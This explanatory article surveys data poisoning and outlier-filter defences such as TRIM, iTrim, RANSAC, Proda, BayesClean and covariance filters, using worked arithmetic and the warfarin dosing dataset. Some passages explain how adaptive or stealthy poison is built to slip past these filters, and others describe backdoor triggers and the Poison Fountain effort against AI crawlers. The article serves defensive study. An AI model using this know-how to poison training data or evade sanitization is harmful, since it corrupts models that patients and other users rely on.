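# Removing Poisoned Training Data as Outliers: Why It Works for Simple Models and Fails for Deep Networks

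## Poisoned training data and how an outlier filter works

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds or alters training examples to change the resulting model. One of the older defences is the outlier filter, also called data sanitization, which scores every training example for how unusual it is and removes the highest scorers before training. Analysts do something similar when they drop an extreme measurement before fitting a line. The filter works well for some simple models but much less well for deep networks, which stack many layers of adjustable parameters and can fit almost any data. However, attackers who know the filter can also poison linear classifiers, and some filters do catch poison in deep networks.

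The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. It considers such attacks hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists real cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with Twitter users, and around the same time spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Models that learn from the open web are easier for strangers to poison. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported that a project named Poison Fountain began asking website owners in January 2026 to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers would collect it. It was unclear how many owners would take part.

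### A pooled dataset

Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow safe range. Too much causes bleeding, and too little allows clots. The right dose differs between patients, so an international consortium pooled patient records to predict it. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) describes a formula built from the records of 4,043 patients and checked on another 1,009.

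Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) used these data as a test case in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*. They count 59 contributors, so the average contribution is 1.7% of the records, or about 86 of those 5,052 patients. A contributor with a grudge, or with a bet against a company's shares, could submit poisoned records without breaking into any system. In their experiments, 2% poisoned data was enough to raise the typical dosing error by about 30%. A contributor's average share depends on who counts as one contributor. *Ensemble of machine learning algorithms using the stacked generalization approach*, a later study of the same consortium's data, refers to 22 research groups, and a whole group would supply about 4.5% on average.

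Each patient record is one training example, with inputs x (age, body weight, genetic variants) and a recorded value y, here the weekly dose on which the patient did well. A model is a function f with adjustable parameters. In a linear model, f multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Training chooses the parameters that minimize a number called the loss.

In linear regression, the loss is computed from the residual, y − f(x), which is the recorded value minus the prediction. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard form, the average of the squared residuals, to which some versions add a penalty on large weights. Because the residuals are squared, large errors contribute disproportionately to the loss. If the model predicts 30 mg a week and the recorded value is 35, the squared residual is 25. If the recorded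 value is 90, the squared residual is 3,600, as much as 144 records with the smaller error.

A poisoned example is one that the attacker has added or altered to change the model. All other examples are clean, even if they contain accidental mistakes such as typing errors. With n clean and p poisoned examples, the poisoning rate is ε = p/(n + p), the poisoned share of the whole training set. Many papers instead report the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, α = p/n, which they sometimes also call ε. The conversion is ε = α/(1 + α). The two are nearly equal at small values (α = 3% gives ε = 2.9%), but α = 30% gives ε = 23%.

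### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker may want to make the model worse for everyone. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that standard performance metrics usually reveal it, though only after the defender has trained the model.

A second aim is to cause one chosen error. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) controlled how an image classifier labelled one particular test image without lowering the classifier's overall performance. One poisoned image was enough when the defender reused a network already trained on other data, but full training required about 50. The attack was "clean-label" because every poisoned image had a label that a human would accept. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, points out that such an attack can't be detected from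 overall performance.

The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared backdoors with general damage on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. Wrong labels on a random 5% of the images cut the test accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from 90.05% to 87.65%. Backdoor poison at the same 5% rate left accuracy almost unchanged at 90.10%, but the model assigned 98.6% of triggered test images to the attacker's chosen class, a share known as the attack success rate.

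The surveys *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that combine text and images, also distinguish general degradation from backdoors that leave ordinary accuracy intact. General degradation can also be hard to notice. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point when 20% of the labels were wrong. A defender who waits for accuracy to drop will therefore miss most targeted attacks and backdoors, which is much of the reason to inspect the data before training.

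How much the attacker knows is partly a modelling choice. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) assumes that the attacker fully knows the clean data and the defender's procedure, because security should not depend on secrecy and a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. Müller and colleagues instead assume an attacker who does not know what kind of model the defender will train and has only a smaller substitute dataset. In both papers the attacker can add examples but cannot change or remove existing ones. This assumption fits systems that collect reviews, sensor readings or patient records from many people.

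The most important thing an attacker can know about a filtered system is how the filter works. An adaptive attacker knows this and chooses poisoned examples that will pass. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that none of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters they considered, but attacks they designed around those filters did. A filter's success against an attack designed without filters in mind is therefore little evidence that it will stop other attacks.

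### The filter in four steps

Koh and colleagues give a general form that covers most filters of this type:

1. Fit a description of normal data. This may be as brief as the average position of each class, or it may be a preliminary model or the whole dataset.
2. Score every example against the description. The score might be the distance to the class average, the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, or the example's loss under the preliminary model.
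3. Remove the examples whose scores lie above a threshold. The defender often sets the threshold to discard a fixed share, for example the top 5% of each class.
4. Train the final model on what remains.

A filter that discards a fixed share of the data will remove clean records whenever that share is larger than the poisoned share, even if its scores are perfect. Suppose 100 of 5,000 records are poisoned and the filter discards 5%, or 250. If every poisoned record ranks at the top, recall (the share of poisoned records that the filter flags) is 100%, but precision (the share of flagged records that are poisoned) is only 40%, because the other 150 discarded records are clean. If nobody has poisoned the data, all 250 are clean.

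Step 1 is the weak point because the defender normally has no certified clean set and fits the description to all the data, including the poison. The warfarin data illustrate the possible effect. *Ensemble of machine learning algorithms using the stacked generalization approach* excluded one patient with a recorded dose of 315 mg a week. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* reports a mean of 32.33 mg and a standard deviation of 17.42 mg for 4,798 patients from the same database. The excluded dose is therefore about 16 standard deviations above the mean, and almost any rule would flag it.

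Now suppose that 2% of all records had that dose. The mean would rise to 38 mg and the standard deviation to 43 mg, so each of those records would lie only 6.4 standard deviations from the mean. If 10% had it, they would lie only 2.9 standard deviations away, and a filter that removes everything beyond three standard deviations would keep them all. It would keep them even if the dose were more extreme, because a single value shared by a fraction ε of the data can never lie more than √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean, which is exactly 3 for ε = 10%.

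Steinhardt and colleagues measured the same weakness in a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. If the filter knew the true class averages, they could bound the test error under any attack at about 7%. When it had to estimate the averages from the poisoned data, their attack drove the error to 40%. They could still certify the estimated filter with 5 or fewer poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, so contamination of the description is mainly a problem when there is a lot of poison. Fixing the description in advance avoids the problem, for instance by admitting only documents made up of approved words, but few tasks allow a rule that simple.

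### Why effective poison should look different

Outlier filtering is based on the assumption that poisoned examples that resemble clean ones act like additional clean data during training, so they should not change the model much. Under this assumption, an attacker who wants to change the model more must use examples that look different, and a filter can find those.

Algebra supports this for linear regression. Training settles where the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel out, and an example's pull on each weight is proportional to its residual times the corresponding input. (The argument also holds with a penalty on large weights.) Once poison has shifted the model, the clean examples pull it back, and the poisoned examples must together pull equally hard the other way. If the poison is 2% of the data, the average poisoned example must pull 49 times as hard as the clean examples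 do on average. A strong pull requires a large residual or inputs far from the rest (high leverage), and the defender can measure both.

The argument has a gap because the average pull of the clean examples is small even though many of them pull hard individually. They pull in all directions and mostly cancel out. Poisoned examples that all pull the same way can therefore shift the model even if none of them pulls harder than an ordinary clean example.

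Random errors partly cancel out, but an attacker can choose errors that all point the same way. A hundred independent errors of equal size and random sign typically add up to about ten times a single error, whereas a hundred pointing the same way add up to a hundred times. Classical robust statistics mostly dealt with random errors. Jagielski and colleagues note that its methods give guarantees against noise and outliers, yet an attacker can generate misleading points with the same mean and covariance as the real data. Koh and colleagues similarly note that anomaly detectors are suited to anomalies that arise independently but have trouble with points that an attacker has placed together.

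The assumption that poisoned points are outliers is reasonable for careless attackers and accidental errors, but with other attackers it holds only under certain conditions. A filter that relies on it works only if the poison differs from clean data in the quantity the filter measures, most of the data is clean, a usable estimate of ε is available, and the clean data is regular enough that removing some of it does little harm.

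An outlier filter can catch a poisoned example only if the example is unusual in the quantity the filter measures. Khan and Abusaqer's label-flipping test left the images unchanged, so a filter that examined only the images could not have detected the poisoning, but one that compared each label with a model's prediction might have. For neural networks, a filter can also measure the internal activations that an input produces.

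An outlier filter needs most of the data to be clean, because otherwise it would treat the poisoned records as normal. Jagielski and colleagues write this requirement as α < 1. Real attackers will rarely control half of a dataset, but a clean majority overall does not guarantee one in every subgroup. The study that removed the 315 mg patient also excluded 17 patients with rare variants of a gene that affects the dose. Eighteen poisoned records with those variants would outnumber the genuine ones, at a poisoning rate of only about 0.3% in a database of 6,256 people.

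The attacker may know ε, but the defender does not, and it may well be zero. Müller and colleagues criticise earlier work for giving the defender the true value. They tried different guesses of ε in TRIM, a regression filter by Jagielski and colleagues that needs it as an input. Guessing too low left poison in the data, guessing too high removed useful clean records, and both raised the error.

The harm from removing a clean example depends on the task. Steinhardt and colleagues explicitly base their guarantees on the assumption that clean outliers have little effect on the model. That assumption is doubtful for warfarin. In the 2009 study, the genetic formula helped most for patients who needed 21 mg a week or less, or 49 mg or more. A filter that trims unusual doses removes the most extreme doses in those two groups first, and a model trained without the 17 patients with rare variants has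 no data from which to learn their dose.

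## Linear regression: removing the points with the largest errors

Outlier filters have worked best in linear regression, where the arithmetic is simple enough to show exactly why a filter fails when it does. Most later work starts from TRIM, the filter that Jagielski and colleagues published in 2018. TRIM fits a line, drops the points farthest from it, fits a new line to the rest and repeats. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, trace the idea to Legendre, who in 1805 advised rejecting equations with errors too large to accept and solving for the unknowns from the others. This approach can fail because the defender measures the errors from a line that the poison has already moved.

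### Leverage

With one input, least squares fits the line y = a + bx that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. The solution is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² and a = ȳ − b·x̄,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and the recorded values. Each recorded value enters the slope multiplied by x − x̄, so a point whose input is far from the average pulls harder than a point in the middle. Leverage measures this pull. If the recorded value of one point rises by 1, the fitted line at that point rises by the point's leverage,

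h = 1/N + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where N is the number of points and the sum runs over all of them.

In a small example, the six clean points (0,0), (1,1), ..., (5,5) lie on the line y = x. An attacker adds two copies of (7,0), so ε is 25% and α is 33%. Least squares on all eight points then gives about y = 1.83 + 0.013x, which is almost flat.

Each poisoned point has a leverage of 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the clean point (3,3). The two poisoned points share an input, so their effects add up, and lowering both by 1 lowers the fitted line at x = 7 by 0.73. The attacker placed them 7 below the true line, which lowers the fitted line by 5.08 at that input and leaves the poisoned points with residuals of only 1.92. The clean points (5,5) and (4,4) have larger residuals, 3.11 and 2.12. A defender who deletes the two worst-fitting points therefore deletes clean data and keeps both poisoned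 points, a problem statisticians call masking.

### Huber's loss, RANSAC and RONI

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with four older defences. They left one, a robust regression method by Chen and colleagues, out of their graphs because its results varied so much. That method makes strong assumptions about the data that the real datasets did not meet. The other three, Huber's loss, RANSAC and RONI, each fail for a different reason.

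Huber's loss, from 1964, squares small residuals but grows only linearly beyond a threshold, so a very large error no longer dominates the fit. But a point's pull on the slope is the product of the effects of its residual and its input, and the loss limits only the first. It therefore handles wrong values well at ordinary inputs but badly at high-leverage ones. The extreme version of the loss adds up absolute errors everywhere. In the example, the line y = x then has a total error of 14, all of it from the poison, while y = 2.8 − 0.4x has a total of 12.6, so the poisoned line fits better even though no error is squared. If the attacker instead puts the two points at (3,−4), they are still 7 below the true line but lie in the middle of the inputs. Then y = x again has a total of 14, and every line through the poison has a total of at least 35.

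RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to a random sample and counts how many points lie too far from it. If there are too many, it discards the model and draws another sample. This would solve the eight-point example, since 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain no poison and each of those gives y = x. But larger problems need larger samples, and the smallest that Jagielski and colleagues tried had 25 points. At a poisoning rate of 20%, only about one such sample in 265 is free of poison. An attacker can also place poison just within the allowed distance of the line, and many such points on the same side will still tilt the model.

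RONI (reject on negative impact) trains the model with and without each point, and rejects the point if including it makes predictions on a validation set noticeably worse. Its inventors built it for spam filters, where a single email containing every word in the dictionary noticeably worsens the filter's predictions. In a regression, one record among hundreds rarely changes the model enough for RONI to detect, particularly with a validation set of 50 records, the size used in the comparison. The validation set may also contain poisoned records. An attacker can pass any test that examines points one at a time by spreading the damage over many of them.

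### TRIM

TRIM needs to know p, the number of poisoned points, and therefore n = N − p, the number of clean ones. It then works as follows:

1. Choose n of the N points at random.
2. Fit the regression to those n points.
3. Compute the residuals of all N points under this model, and keep the n points with the smallest.
4. Refit the regression to the points just kept.
5. If the loss on the kept points is the same as in the previous round, stop and return the model. Otherwise go back to step 3.

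A point that TRIM drops in one round can return in the next, which is an advantage over filters that score the data only once.

The procedure always stops. Step 3 cannot raise the loss because it picks the n points with the smallest residuals, and step 4 cannot because the refit minimizes the loss on those points. There are only finitely many sets of n points, so the loss must eventually stop falling. The number of possible sets is very large for real data, but Jagielski and colleagues never needed more than a few dozen rounds.

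The procedure can stop at a bad fit. Suppose the defender in the eight-point example starts with the line fitted to all the data, as in the version by Bhatia and colleagues. Trimming two points removes (5,5) and (4,4), as above. The line refitted to the other six is about y = 1.44 − 0.13x, which is worse than the first because it slopes the wrong way. The poisoned points have residuals of 0.51 under this line, while the two trimmed clean points have residuals of 3.09 and 4.22. The next round therefore drops the same two points, the loss stays the same, and the procedure stops with a mean squared error of 1.20 on the points it kept. Keeping the six clean points would have given y = x and an error of 0.

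The procedure has reached a local minimum, where neither trimming nor refitting can improve the result, although a much better solution exists. If it starts from the six clean points instead, it finds y = x immediately. TRIM starts with a random set of six points, and there are 28 possible sets. Seven lead to y = x, 19 lead to one of three poisoned solutions (with errors of 1.20, 1.70 and 2.55), and two produce an exact tie, so their result depends on how the tie is broken.

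A single random start may fail, but if each succeeds at least one time in four, ten starts would find the right line about 94% of the time, and the defender could recognize it by its lower error. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. It also traces this approach to the least trimmed squares estimator, which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984.

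Random restarts like TRIM's help less with large datasets. A random 80% of 5,000 records contains almost the same share of poison as the full dataset, so the starting lines are all similar. Very small starting sets vary more, and some will be entirely clean. In the example, 15 of the 28 pairs of points give y = x immediately.

*A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* describes the same trim and refit, called the "concentration step", and explains that repeating it leads only to a local minimum. The FAST-LTS algorithm, from Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's *Computing LTS Regression for Large Data Sets*, therefore applies the step to many random subsamples. By default, the Python library robpy draws 500 starting subsets, applies two steps to each and keeps the ten best models. *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) uses the same alternation but reports that a single random start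 usually came close to the optimum, though without any guarantee.

Bhatia and colleagues give conditions under which the loop provably finds the true line. The attacker may change recorded values after seeing all the data but may not change the inputs, and no small group of inputs may be too extreme compared with the rest. If the clean data contain no noise, the loop recovers the line exactly. For normally distributed inputs, their proof covers attacks on fewer than one record in 65, or about 1.5%. This limit is conservative, since the method still worked in their experiments with about 40% of the values corrupted. The eight-point example is far from meeting the proof's conditions, because a quarter of its data is poisoned and all the poison is at the most extreme input.

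Bhatia and colleagues also explain why no method can recover the true line when an attacker controls half of the values. The attacker can make that half fit a different line perfectly, and nothing in the data then indicates which line is true.

Placing all the poison at one spot, as in the example, can be the attacker's best choice. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (2026) studies a database index that predicts the positions of its keys with straight-line fits. If the attacker wants to increase the largest prediction error and may duplicate existing keys, some optimal attack puts every poisoned entry on a single genuine key. For mean squared error, earlier researchers had conjectured that an optimal attack needs at most three locations.

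### The error bound

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a bound on the damage, Theorem 2. It concerns the problem that TRIM tries to solve, which is to find the set of n points and the line that together give the smallest mean squared error. Let M be the smallest mean squared error that any line achieves on the n clean points. The proof has three steps.

- The clean points are themselves a set of size n, so they are one of the allowed choices. The best choice must do at least as well, which means that its squared residuals add up to at most nM.
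- There are only αn poisoned points. Any set of n points therefore contains at least (1 − α)n clean ones.
- Squared residuals are never negative, so those of the clean points in the chosen set also add up to at most nM. Dividing by (1 − α)n shows that their average is at most M/(1 − α).

The same argument works with a penalty on large weights if M includes the penalty. The proof assumes nothing about how the clean data are distributed or how the attacker chose the poison, which is unusual for such results. For α = 20%, the error on those clean points is at most 1.25 times the clean optimum. A poisoning rate of 20% corresponds to α = 25% and a factor of 1.33. The factor grows without limit as the poison approaches half of the data.

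The bound applies to the global optimum, which TRIM may not reach. In the eight-point example, M is 0 and α is one third, so the optimal solution must fit at least four clean points perfectly, and any two of them determine the line y = x. TRIM got stuck at a non-optimal solution that also contains four clean points, but their mean squared error is 1.67.

Even at the optimum, the bound does not cover αn of the clean points. Jagielski and colleagues argue that for small α the average error on the remaining clean points must be close to the average on all of them. That is reasonable if the points are left out at random, but the optimization favours leaving out those that fit badly. With 18 poisoned records in the warfarin data, the theorem places no limit on the errors for 18 clean patients, who could include all 17 patients with rare gene variants. The bound is also uninformative for a model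 flexible enough to fit every point, including the poisoned ones.

### How well TRIM worked

Jagielski and colleagues ran their experiments on datasets of warfarin doses, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and house prices. They took 1,400 records from each dataset, trained on a third of them, and raised the poisoning rate from 4% to 20% in steps of four percentage points. Their strongest attack adjusted the inputs and recorded values of the poisoned points step by step in whichever direction increased the model's error.

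Without a defence, poisoning raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 156. With 20% poison in the warfarin data, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients under LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero.

TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model for both LASSO and ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. For LASSO on house prices, the error was 6.4% lower than without poison, probably because TRIM also removed some unhelpful clean records. TRIM took 0.02 seconds on the house prices, compared with 0.33 for RANSAC, 7.9 for Huber regression and 15.7 for RONI.

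Jagielski and colleagues report that Huber's error was 1,295 times TRIM's, RANSAC's was 75 times and RONI's was 71 times. These factors are not typical. In one ridge regression test, RANSAC's error was 4.66 times that of the unpoisoned model, so TRIM's advantage there was less than fivefold. But the older methods were sometimes worse than no defense. Huber regression's error was more than three times that of an undefended ridge model, and RONI's was 18% higher.

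The experiments favoured TRIM in two ways. TRIM and RANSAC both received the exact number of poisoned points, and the attacker targeted an unprotected model without trying to evade the filter. The 1% result therefore shows that TRIM can remove conspicuous poison when the defender knows how many points are poisoned.

### When the defender does not know ε

Statisticians have long dealt with an unknown share of bad data by assuming that the share is large. The regression function in PhysioNet's *ECG-Kit 1.0*, a toolbox for heart recordings, keeps about 75% of the points by default and lets the user choose any share from half upwards. The default is safe if the data are plentiful and regular, but it discards about a quarter of the records even when nobody has tampered with them.

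Müller and colleagues tested TRIM on data with 4% poison, giving it guesses of the poisoned share from 0% to 10%, and it did worse whenever the guess was too low or too high. People usually choose such a setting by trying several values and comparing the results on data held back from training, but here that data would contain poison too.

Their solution, iTrim, uses the training loss instead. While TRIM is still removing poison with very large residuals, each increase in the guess lowers the training loss sharply. Once that poison is gone, further increases only remove ordinary points, and the loss barely changes. iTrim tries evenly spaced guesses, starting at zero, and selects the first one whose training loss differs from the previous guess's by less than a threshold t. With all values scaled between 0 and 1, they set t to 0.001 and found that anything from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about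 equally well.

Taken literally, this rule overshoots by one step. If the loss stops falling at a guess of 4%, the first small difference appears at the next guess, 6%. On unpoisoned data, the rule can never select zero, which has no previous guess to compare with. Overshooting matters little if the steps are small, and for a defender who suspects poison it is probably better than stopping one step early.

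The tests covered 26 datasets, poisoning rates from 0% to 10%, four kinds of linear regression and three nonlinear methods. iTrim beat ordinary TRIM in almost all of them, most clearly at low poisoning rates. However, TRIM was at a disadvantage because it had to assume a fixed poisoning rate of 14%, well above any of the true rates.

Müller and colleagues also used a different attack from the one in the TRIM paper. Their attacker copies the inputs of real records from a similar dataset and changes only the recorded value, moving it to the opposite end of the plausible range. Adding 4% of such records doubled the mean squared error of most models. For warfarin, with 2% poison, the mean absolute errors in mg a week were:

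| Model | Clean data | 2% poison | 2% poison, then iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (linear) | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 |
| Huber regression (linear) | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| LASSO (linear) | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Kernel ridge (nonlinear) | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| Neural network (nonlinear) | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression (nonlinear) | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
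| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 |

With the poison, the median model predicted a dose within 20% of the correct one for 21% fewer patients, and iTrim removed nearly all of this effect. iTrim also helped the nonlinear models, although support vector regression did not fully recover. A residual filter can therefore work on a small neural network, at least when the poison conflicts so clearly with the clean data.

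Without any filter, Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. By contrast, it performed very poorly in the TRIM paper, probably because the outliers there were of a different kind. Müller and colleagues left the inputs ordinary and made the recorded values extreme, like the poison at (3,−4) in the small example, and Huber's loss limits the effect of such points. Jagielski and colleagues found that the most effective poison lies near the corners of the input range, where leverage is high and Huber's loss gives little protection. They also used up to ten times as much poison.

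Nonlinear models can withstand some poison that damages linear regression. Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a simpler attack that rounds every input to the edge of its range. When Müller and colleagues tried it on a neural network with 10% poison, the mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Few genuine records have all their inputs at these extremes, so a flexible model can fit the poison there without changing its predictions elsewhere. A straight line cannot, because a change at one end affects the whole line. Even a flexible model cannot avoid the damage when poison contradicts clean records at the same inputs, unless it can fit each point separately.

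iTrim replaces the need to know ε with the assumption that poison has much larger residuals than clean data. If it doesn't, the training loss has no sharp bend and the rule has nothing to find.

### Later attacks and filters

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a stronger attack and a new filter. Earlier attacks maximized the model's error on clean data. The new attack maximizes the error on the combined data, including the poison already added, so that the whole training set becomes more scattered. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the increase in error over the older attack ranged from 8%, for ridge regression on warfarin doses, to about fourfold, on bicycle rentals. Scattering the data more widely also makes the poison easier to see, and after filtering, the old and new attacks left nearly identical errors.

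Their filter, Proda, avoids TRIM's dependence on the starting point by using many small random groups. It fits a line to each group, collects the n points closest to that line, refits the line to them and finally keeps the result with the lowest error. At least one group should be free of poison. A group of γ points is clean with probability (1 − ε)^γ, so the number of groups needed for a failure chance of 1 in 100,000 is

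ln(0.00001) / ln(1 − (1 − ε)^γ).

At ε = 20%, Proda must sample about 38 groups if each has six points, but roughly 807,000 if each has 50. As Wen and colleagues stress, Proda's worst case is far better than TRIM's, but by their estimates TRIM is usually much faster.

The formula also shows why Proda is hard to use with many inputs. A group needs at least one more point than there are inputs, and the warfarin data have 204 inputs once each category becomes a separate column. At 20% poison, fewer than one in 10¹⁹ groups of 205 records would be clean. At 2% poison, about 700 groups would be enough even with all 204 inputs. Wen and colleagues tested the defences on only three to eight inputs per dataset because of the computation required.

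When ε is unknown, they recommend assuming 20%, which they regard as a realistic upper limit. In their results, this did no harm when the true rate was lower. Assuming 10% when the true rate was 20% left the warfarin error at 0.104, compared with 0.036 for clean data. But they computed the error on the records that the filter had kept, and removing badly fitting records always lowers that error. Müller and colleagues used separate test data, which better shows how the model will predict for new patients, and found that guessing too high reduced accuracy.

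More recent work has focused on poisoned points that do not stand out. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who tries to damage the model while keeping the poisoned points about as close to the line fitted to clean data as ordinary records are. A weight sets the balance between these two goals. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence is in use.

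If a share ε of the records, spread evenly over the inputs, all lie one standard deviation above the true line, the fitted line rises by ε standard deviations, although no single record looks unusual. Each such point does less damage than an obvious outlier, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control that many points in sensor data, because many devices share the same hardware, so an attacker who can break into one can often break into the rest.

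They tested poisoning rates of up to 45% on datasets on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences, including TRIM and Huber regression, gave a larger test error than training on the poisoned data with no defence. The same happened in some cases with the most conspicuous poison, against which some defences helped only at poisoning rates below about 15%. Small neural networks with two hidden layers were even harder to protect.

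This is strong evidence that residual filters depend on visible poison, but the comparison with no defence puts the filters at a disadvantage when poisoning rates are low. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set them to reject 40% of the data so that they could handle heavy poisoning. Some of the harm at low rates therefore comes from overestimating ε, and a filter with a better estimate might do less damage.

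A separate test, on artificial data with one input, does not have this weakness. They gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, and it still began to miss some at a poisoning rate of about 24%. They believe the line has by then shifted so far that the average clean point fits it no better than the average poisoned one. The defense fails in the same way in the eight-point example, where 25% of the points are poisoned.

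Their own filter, BayesClean, does not need ε. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation, and rejects points outside a band around the prediction. Conflicting data increase the estimated noise and widen the band, so the filter becomes less aggressive as poison accumulates, when TRIM would start to discard clean records. BayesClean outperformed most of the other filters at poisoning rates above roughly 20% to 30% and was competitive at lower rates.

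The defense can also remove much of the clean data. In the experiments, the band extended only half a standard deviation to either side. If clean errors follow a normal distribution, about 62% of them fall outside it, and the defense would discard those points. That would be too great a loss for a defender who has little data or needs to keep important unusual cases.

Another approach looks for what the poisoned points have in common. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) analyses targeted attacks in which the attacker adds the same signal to many inputs. It derives how that signal appears in the weights of a linear regression, and uses this to build a test that flags suspicious directions in the raw data before training. The test covers only poison that shares one signal, and the theory does not extend to deep networks, although the paper's experiments on them gave strong results.

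## Many dimensions: distance filters, covariance filters and their guarantees

Unlike TRIM, a distance filter doesn't need a fitted model. It removes the records farthest from the average, which works well enough when each record has only one or two measurements. But an image or email can have thousands, and with that many, very harmful poison may be no farther from the average than the clean data.

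### Distance in 10,000 dimensions

Suppose each record has d = 10,000 measurements, and that in clean records these are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance from a clean record to the mean is the sum of its 10,000 squared measurements. These average 1 each, so the sum is about 10,000 and the distance is about 100. Chance variations mostly cancel in such a long sum, so nearly all clean records are at a distance of 98 to 102 from the mean, and none are close to it.

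An attacker now adds poison until it makes up 1% of the data, and puts all of it at a single point 100 away from the mean, about as far as a typical clean record. The poison shifts the mean by 1% of 100, or 1, which is one standard deviation of the clean data in that direction. The poison is then 99 away from the shifted mean, while the clean records are still about 100 away, so a filter that discards the farthest 5% would remove only clean records.

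Checking each measurement separately doesn't help. The attacker can choose the point at which every measurement equals 1, because its distance from the mean is √(10,000 × 1²) = 100. Each value is then one standard deviation above average, which is ordinary. Only the combination is unusual, since no clean record is above average on all 10,000 measurements.

In one dimension, poison within three standard deviations of the mean can shift it by at most 3ε. In d dimensions, poison at a typical distance from the mean can shift it by ε√d, which grows without limit as d increases.

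Medians have the same problem. In the example, the median of each measurement moves by only 0.0127, but 10,000 such errors combine to a distance of 1.27, slightly larger than the mean's error. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all records) can also have an error that grows with √d. Tukey's median avoids this by limiting the error in every direction at once, but computing it is NP-hard.

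*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) reports the effect in simulations with 10% poison and 100 to 400 dimensions. The errors of distance pruning, the geometric median and a version of RANSAC all grew with the number of dimensions, even though every dataset had at least 100,000 records.

### Excess variance

The poison in the example is 100 standard deviations out along the direction in which it shifts the mean, so a defender who knew that direction could easily remove the poison. The defender can find the direction from the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of every measurement and the covariance of every pair. The matrix gives the variance of the data along any line, and a standard computation finds the line with the most variance, known as the top eigenvector.

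Along any direction, the variance of the combined data is

(1 − ε) × (clean variance) + ε × (variance of the poison) + ε(1 − ε)D²,

where D is the distance between the average clean record and the average poisoned record in that direction. With ε = 1% and D = 100, the last term is 0.01 × 0.99 × 10,000 = 99. The variance in the poisoned direction is therefore about 100, compared with about 1 everywhere else.

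Poison shifts the mean by δ = εD, so D = δ/ε and the last term of the formula equals (1 − ε)δ²/ε, or about δ²/ε when ε is small. Any attacker who wants to shift the mean by δ must add at least this much variance, and scattering the poison adds more. A smaller share of poison is more conspicuous for the same shift, because each poisoned record has to lie farther out. Shifting the mean by 1 adds 99 to the variance at ε = 1%, but only 9 at ε = 10%.

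Conversely, if the clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction and the combined data's variance doesn't exceed 1 + λ in any direction, the poison can't have shifted the mean by much more than √(ελ). For ε = 1% and a maximum variance of 2, this limit is about 0.1. A defender can check the combined data's variance without identifying any poisoned records.

Some poison will pass the check, but it does little harm. Suppose 10,000 of a million records are poisoned, and the attacker places each one at a distance of 100 from the mean, in a random direction. Their effects mostly cancel, and the mean moves by about 0.01, which is a tenth of its ordinary sampling error. Diakonikolas and Kane note that telling such records from clean ones may be impossible but is also unnecessary. For the mean, then, harmful poison provably must look unusual, provided the defender knows how much the clean data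 vary.

### The covariance filter

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced a filter based on this relation:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the data.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is no larger than clean data could plausibly produce, stop and return the mean.
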